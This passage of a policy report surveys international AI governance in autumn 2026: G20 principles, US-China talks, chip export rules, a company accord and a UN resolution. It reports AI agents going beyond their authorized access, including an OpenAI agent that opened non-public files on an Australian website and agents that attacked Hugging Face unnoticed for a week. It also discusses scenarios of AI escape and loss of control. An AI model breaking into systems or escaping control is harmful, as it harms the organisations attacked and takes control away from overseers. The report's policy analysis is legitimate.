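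G20 ministers accepted much of this reasoning on 2 September, when they endorsed the Carolina Principles at a meeting in North Carolina. These American guidelines call on countries to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators for it and consider the downsides of delay, according to Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. China and Russia agreed to them, as did Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye, whose leaders or ministers signed the Finnish and Norwegian call less than three weeks later. The two texts are not easy to reconcile, though these four countries could argue that an international institution is not the same as a new national regulator.

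Sector rules are also poorly suited to an AI agent that breaks into whatever computer is useful to it. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a website for health insurance statistics. A review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. Australians cannot vote for the politicians who regulate OpenAI, so they have some reason to want another way to influence how it is regulated.

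At the North Carolina meeting, Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, advised governments to "regulate practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. This advice is sensible for harms that people can repair, but not for a permanent loss of control.

China wants the UN to be the main forum, and took this position at its first official AI talks with the United States, in Geneva in 2024, according to the Chinese government. In September 2026 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to the Russian outlet CNews in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). A month later China published its "Xiong'an Vision", which combines UN-centred rules with more open-source cooperation for developing countries, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN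 Rules* (Mills, 2026).

The Chinese position is strongest on freedom of choice. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so a ministry in Jakarta can run the model on its own computers and keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. The UN also gives every country a voice. Mills cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in seven major initiatives on governing AI.

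Open models are harder to reconcile with Xi Jinping's wish to keep AI under human control at all times, because nobody can recall the weights once a company has released them. Open release and constant human control are compatible only as long as developers keep their most dangerous models closed, and China would then have to explain who decides which models those are.

Britain was not among the first signatories either, but it favours common standards and has its own government institute for testing AI. It will also chair the G20 in 2027, which, unlike the G7, includes China and Russia. Common standards are attractive because countries can agree on how to test a model before they agree on who should govern AI. If laboratories in London, Beijing and California run the same test of whether a model can copy itself and get different results, their scientists can find out why.

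Standards alone would not oblige anyone to stop. The G20 works by consensus, so any member could remove a test it disliked, and the host has much influence over who attends. When the United States hosted G20 finance talks, it did not invite South Africa, and Spain was also absent, according to iDNES.cz's *Washington doporučil zemím G20 další cla. Zúčastnili se i Musk a Zuckerberg*. The leaders of both countries had signed the September call.

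### Countries that depend on foreign AI

For many governments, the most immediate threat to their independence is another government. In June, the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from its two best models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everybody for 18 days. A foreign company that had built its customer service on them lost access through no fault of its own and had nobody to appeal to.

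On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim is understandable, because US export controls achieve little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips abroad. But the exemption means that a Singaporean company needs permission for chips that an American competitor in Singapore can get without it.

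Trump went further on 20 November, saying he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he carried this out, other countries would have to rent more of their AI from computers on American soil, where the US government could order it stopped.

The obvious answer is for each country to build its own AI. This makes joint control harder, because inspectors have more places to visit and more governments have secrets to protect. Suppose that each country with frontier AI has a 1 per cent chance per year of a serious escape, and that these chances are independent. With two such countries and then with twenty, the chance of at least one escape in a year is

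$$1 - 0.99^{2} \approx 2\%, \qquad 1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

The numbers are invented, and a small country might well be more careful than a large one. But an escaped AI could do damage anywhere, so a country that protects its independence in this way may slightly increase the danger to everyone else.

The conflict also arises after a successful inspection. If the proposed institution persuaded governments to suspend a model, a hospital in Nairobi that relied on it would lose the service, as it would if Washington had acted alone. Kenya would at least have been represented at the meeting. A share in joint control may be the most independence a country can realistically get if it cannot build its own frontier model.

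To make that share worth having, governments would have to agree on more than when to stop a model. They might guarantee a replacement for essential services, give notice before a suspension unless the danger is urgent, and let the affected countries challenge the evidence. The signatories' request for expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions is a start, because governments need to understand the test results to dispute them.

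### Control by a few companies or states

Even if people keep firm control of every AI system, most people could still have no influence over AI. Sam Altman warned the G7 leaders in June that the dangers of AI could become an excuse for concentrating power, and Volker Türk complained in September that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI. António Guterres, in his last months as UN Secretary-General, called this "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados.

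Guterres said that power had moved between countries in the past but was now moving from states to a small number of companies and people, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that the horse had "already bolted" and said that only governments willing to pass laws could rein in this concentration of power.

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies the effects of automated decisions, argues that governments have lost control of companies, not of technology. This is a useful correction to talk of rogue machines, because a court can summon the people responsible. The companies decided which agents to build, how to train them and which networks to connect them to. Governments had not required them to disclose much about these decisions.

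The claim is only partly right. In June Washington showed that it could make an AI company withdraw its best products, so it still has considerable control over American companies when it chooses to use it. Most other governments lack that control. And in July OpenAI's staff failed for days to notice that their own agents were carrying out an attack. Even a government with complete authority over the company could not have ordered it to stop the attack until somebody noticed.

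Companies also decide who can use their most powerful tools. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing give advanced cybersecurity abilities only to approved users. The restrictions are probably wise, since criminals would want the same tools too. But each company sets its own criteria, and a bank that fails to qualify may have to defend itself with weaker AI than its competitors have.

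States can concentrate power as well. "Whoever wins SI wins", Trump said on 20 November, using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI. He described the United States and China as the only leading players. If they agreed on good safeguards and kept the technology to themselves, AI would technically be under human control, but more than 190 other countries would depend on those two to consider their interests.

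Some people inside the companies still fear AI itself more. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and wanted researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Stronger laws for companies would help with both fears, but if Wang is right, even a company that obeyed every law could lose control of such a system.

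### Licences, liability and a halt

The Future of Life Institute considers most of these proposals too weak. Its head, Aguirre, welcomed the leaders' calls in September but wanted every country to adopt stricter measures immediately:

- AI companies would need a licence before they develop a system and another before they release it, and would have to guarantee that it is safe and controllable.
- Companies would be liable for harm, and their executives could face criminal charges if the harm was significant.
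- Companies would have to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement.
- Countries would exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets.

A country can do most of this without asking the United States, China or the UN, which is the plan's main advantage over a new institution that might take years to negotiate. Macron has similarly suggested that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call before they can sell their products. A threat to block sales would matter to AI companies if it came from the EU. If Moldova made it alone, a company might hardly notice, while Moldovans would lose a useful service.

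Nobody can currently guarantee that a frontier model is controllable in all circumstances, so a ministry that took the demand for guarantees literally would have to refuse every licence. Aguirre might accept this, since he believes the companies have already lost control of their products. A government that wants to keep developing AI would need a lower standard, such as a maximum failure rate in agreed tests.

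Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes a narrower scheme, according to Biometric Update. A company whose model has serious cyber abilities would confidentially notify a regulator, assess and reduce the risks, and give some users more access than others. It would not need a licence. The scheme is easier for a government to introduce, but it relies on the company to recognise a dangerous model and report it honestly.

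### What governments did after the call

Trump received Xi in Washington three days after the call, and both governments then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses only "AI".

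Beijing had already confirmed in May that China and the United States would hold a dialogue on AI governance, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). In July, Brookings advised them to keep it modest by exchanging technical practices for shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and leaving out export controls and access to American models. It also recommended sending technical experts along with senior officials, because the 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled.

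The incident channel could be the most practical result. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese electricity company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But Washington can only report incidents it knows about. OpenAI took more than a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face, so in a similar case the call would have come after the most dangerous days.

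On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

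An external auditor could still be useful. A board that receives a written warning finds it harder to claim ignorance later, and a company that publicly promises an audit and skips it may have to answer to its investors. The accord fits the American view that companies should control AI and the national government should watch them. It gives other countries no role, even if an AI agent causes damage there.

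On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, on the day the new chip rules took effect. Bessent afterwards announced their understanding on military decisions, but it did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA.

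On 25 November, a UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft.

In the draft, the sponsors oppose the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, call for wider access for developing countries and leave out military uses, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The United States and the EU objected, and Russia's deputy ambassador accused Western countries of looking for pretexts, particularly on technology sharing. The objections may instead have arisen because a promise to share AI widely is hard to reconcile with export controls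 on chips.

Many of the countries that voted for the draft probably cared more about access than about Russia. Still, the Assembly had set up the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote in August 2025. Fifteen months later, fewer than half of the UN's members supported a text on AI, though its sponsors had tried to avoid political language.

Most of that autumn's measures were promises.

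| Date in 2026 | Measure | Who agreed to it or imposed it | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Carolina Principles | G20 ministers | No |
| 21 September | *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | 22 leaders and ministers | No |
| 25–26 September | AI dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | No; both governments announced it as a political commitment |
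| 29 September | White House accord | Trump and six companies | No |
| 16 November | Chip export rules | US Commerce Department | Yes, exporters that need a licence |
| 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions | Trump and Xi | No; it is not in writing |
| 25 November | Russian draft resolution | A UN committee | No, even if the full Assembly adopts it |

The chip rules, the only binding measure in the table, restrict who can use powerful computers rather than what companies may build with them. Some older laws, including the EU's AI Act and a California law, are binding on developers. The US federal process for reviewing models before release is voluntary.

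### Before the Miami summit

In Barbados, Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, which he called "a common foundation for AI safety". Macron said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety but needed to spread more quickly in poorer countries. As at earlier summits, the speakers wanted both more control of AI and wider use of it.

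The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, partly to build support for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. It is also due to vote on the Russian draft in December. Neither the meeting nor the vote will create the institution that Stubb and Støre proposed, though supporters could use the meeting to find out how many governments would help design one.

G20 leaders are to meet in mid-December at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami, where he and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said the United States had stripped down the summit's agenda. The leaders are still due to formally adopt the Carolina Principles.

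In September, ministers had already interpreted the principles differently. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, supported innovation but insisted on close international coordination after the recent attacks by AI models. It also reports that Altman asked for international standards and oversight, whereas Eastland lists him among the executives who backed a hands-off approach. He may have wanted light rules for ordinary uses of AI and stricter ones for its most dangerous abilities.

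Before the ministers met, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). If the leaders adopt the principles in Miami, the G20 will have advised its members against new AI regulators just before Britain takes over the presidency. Britain will then have to look for common standards that existing regulators can apply.
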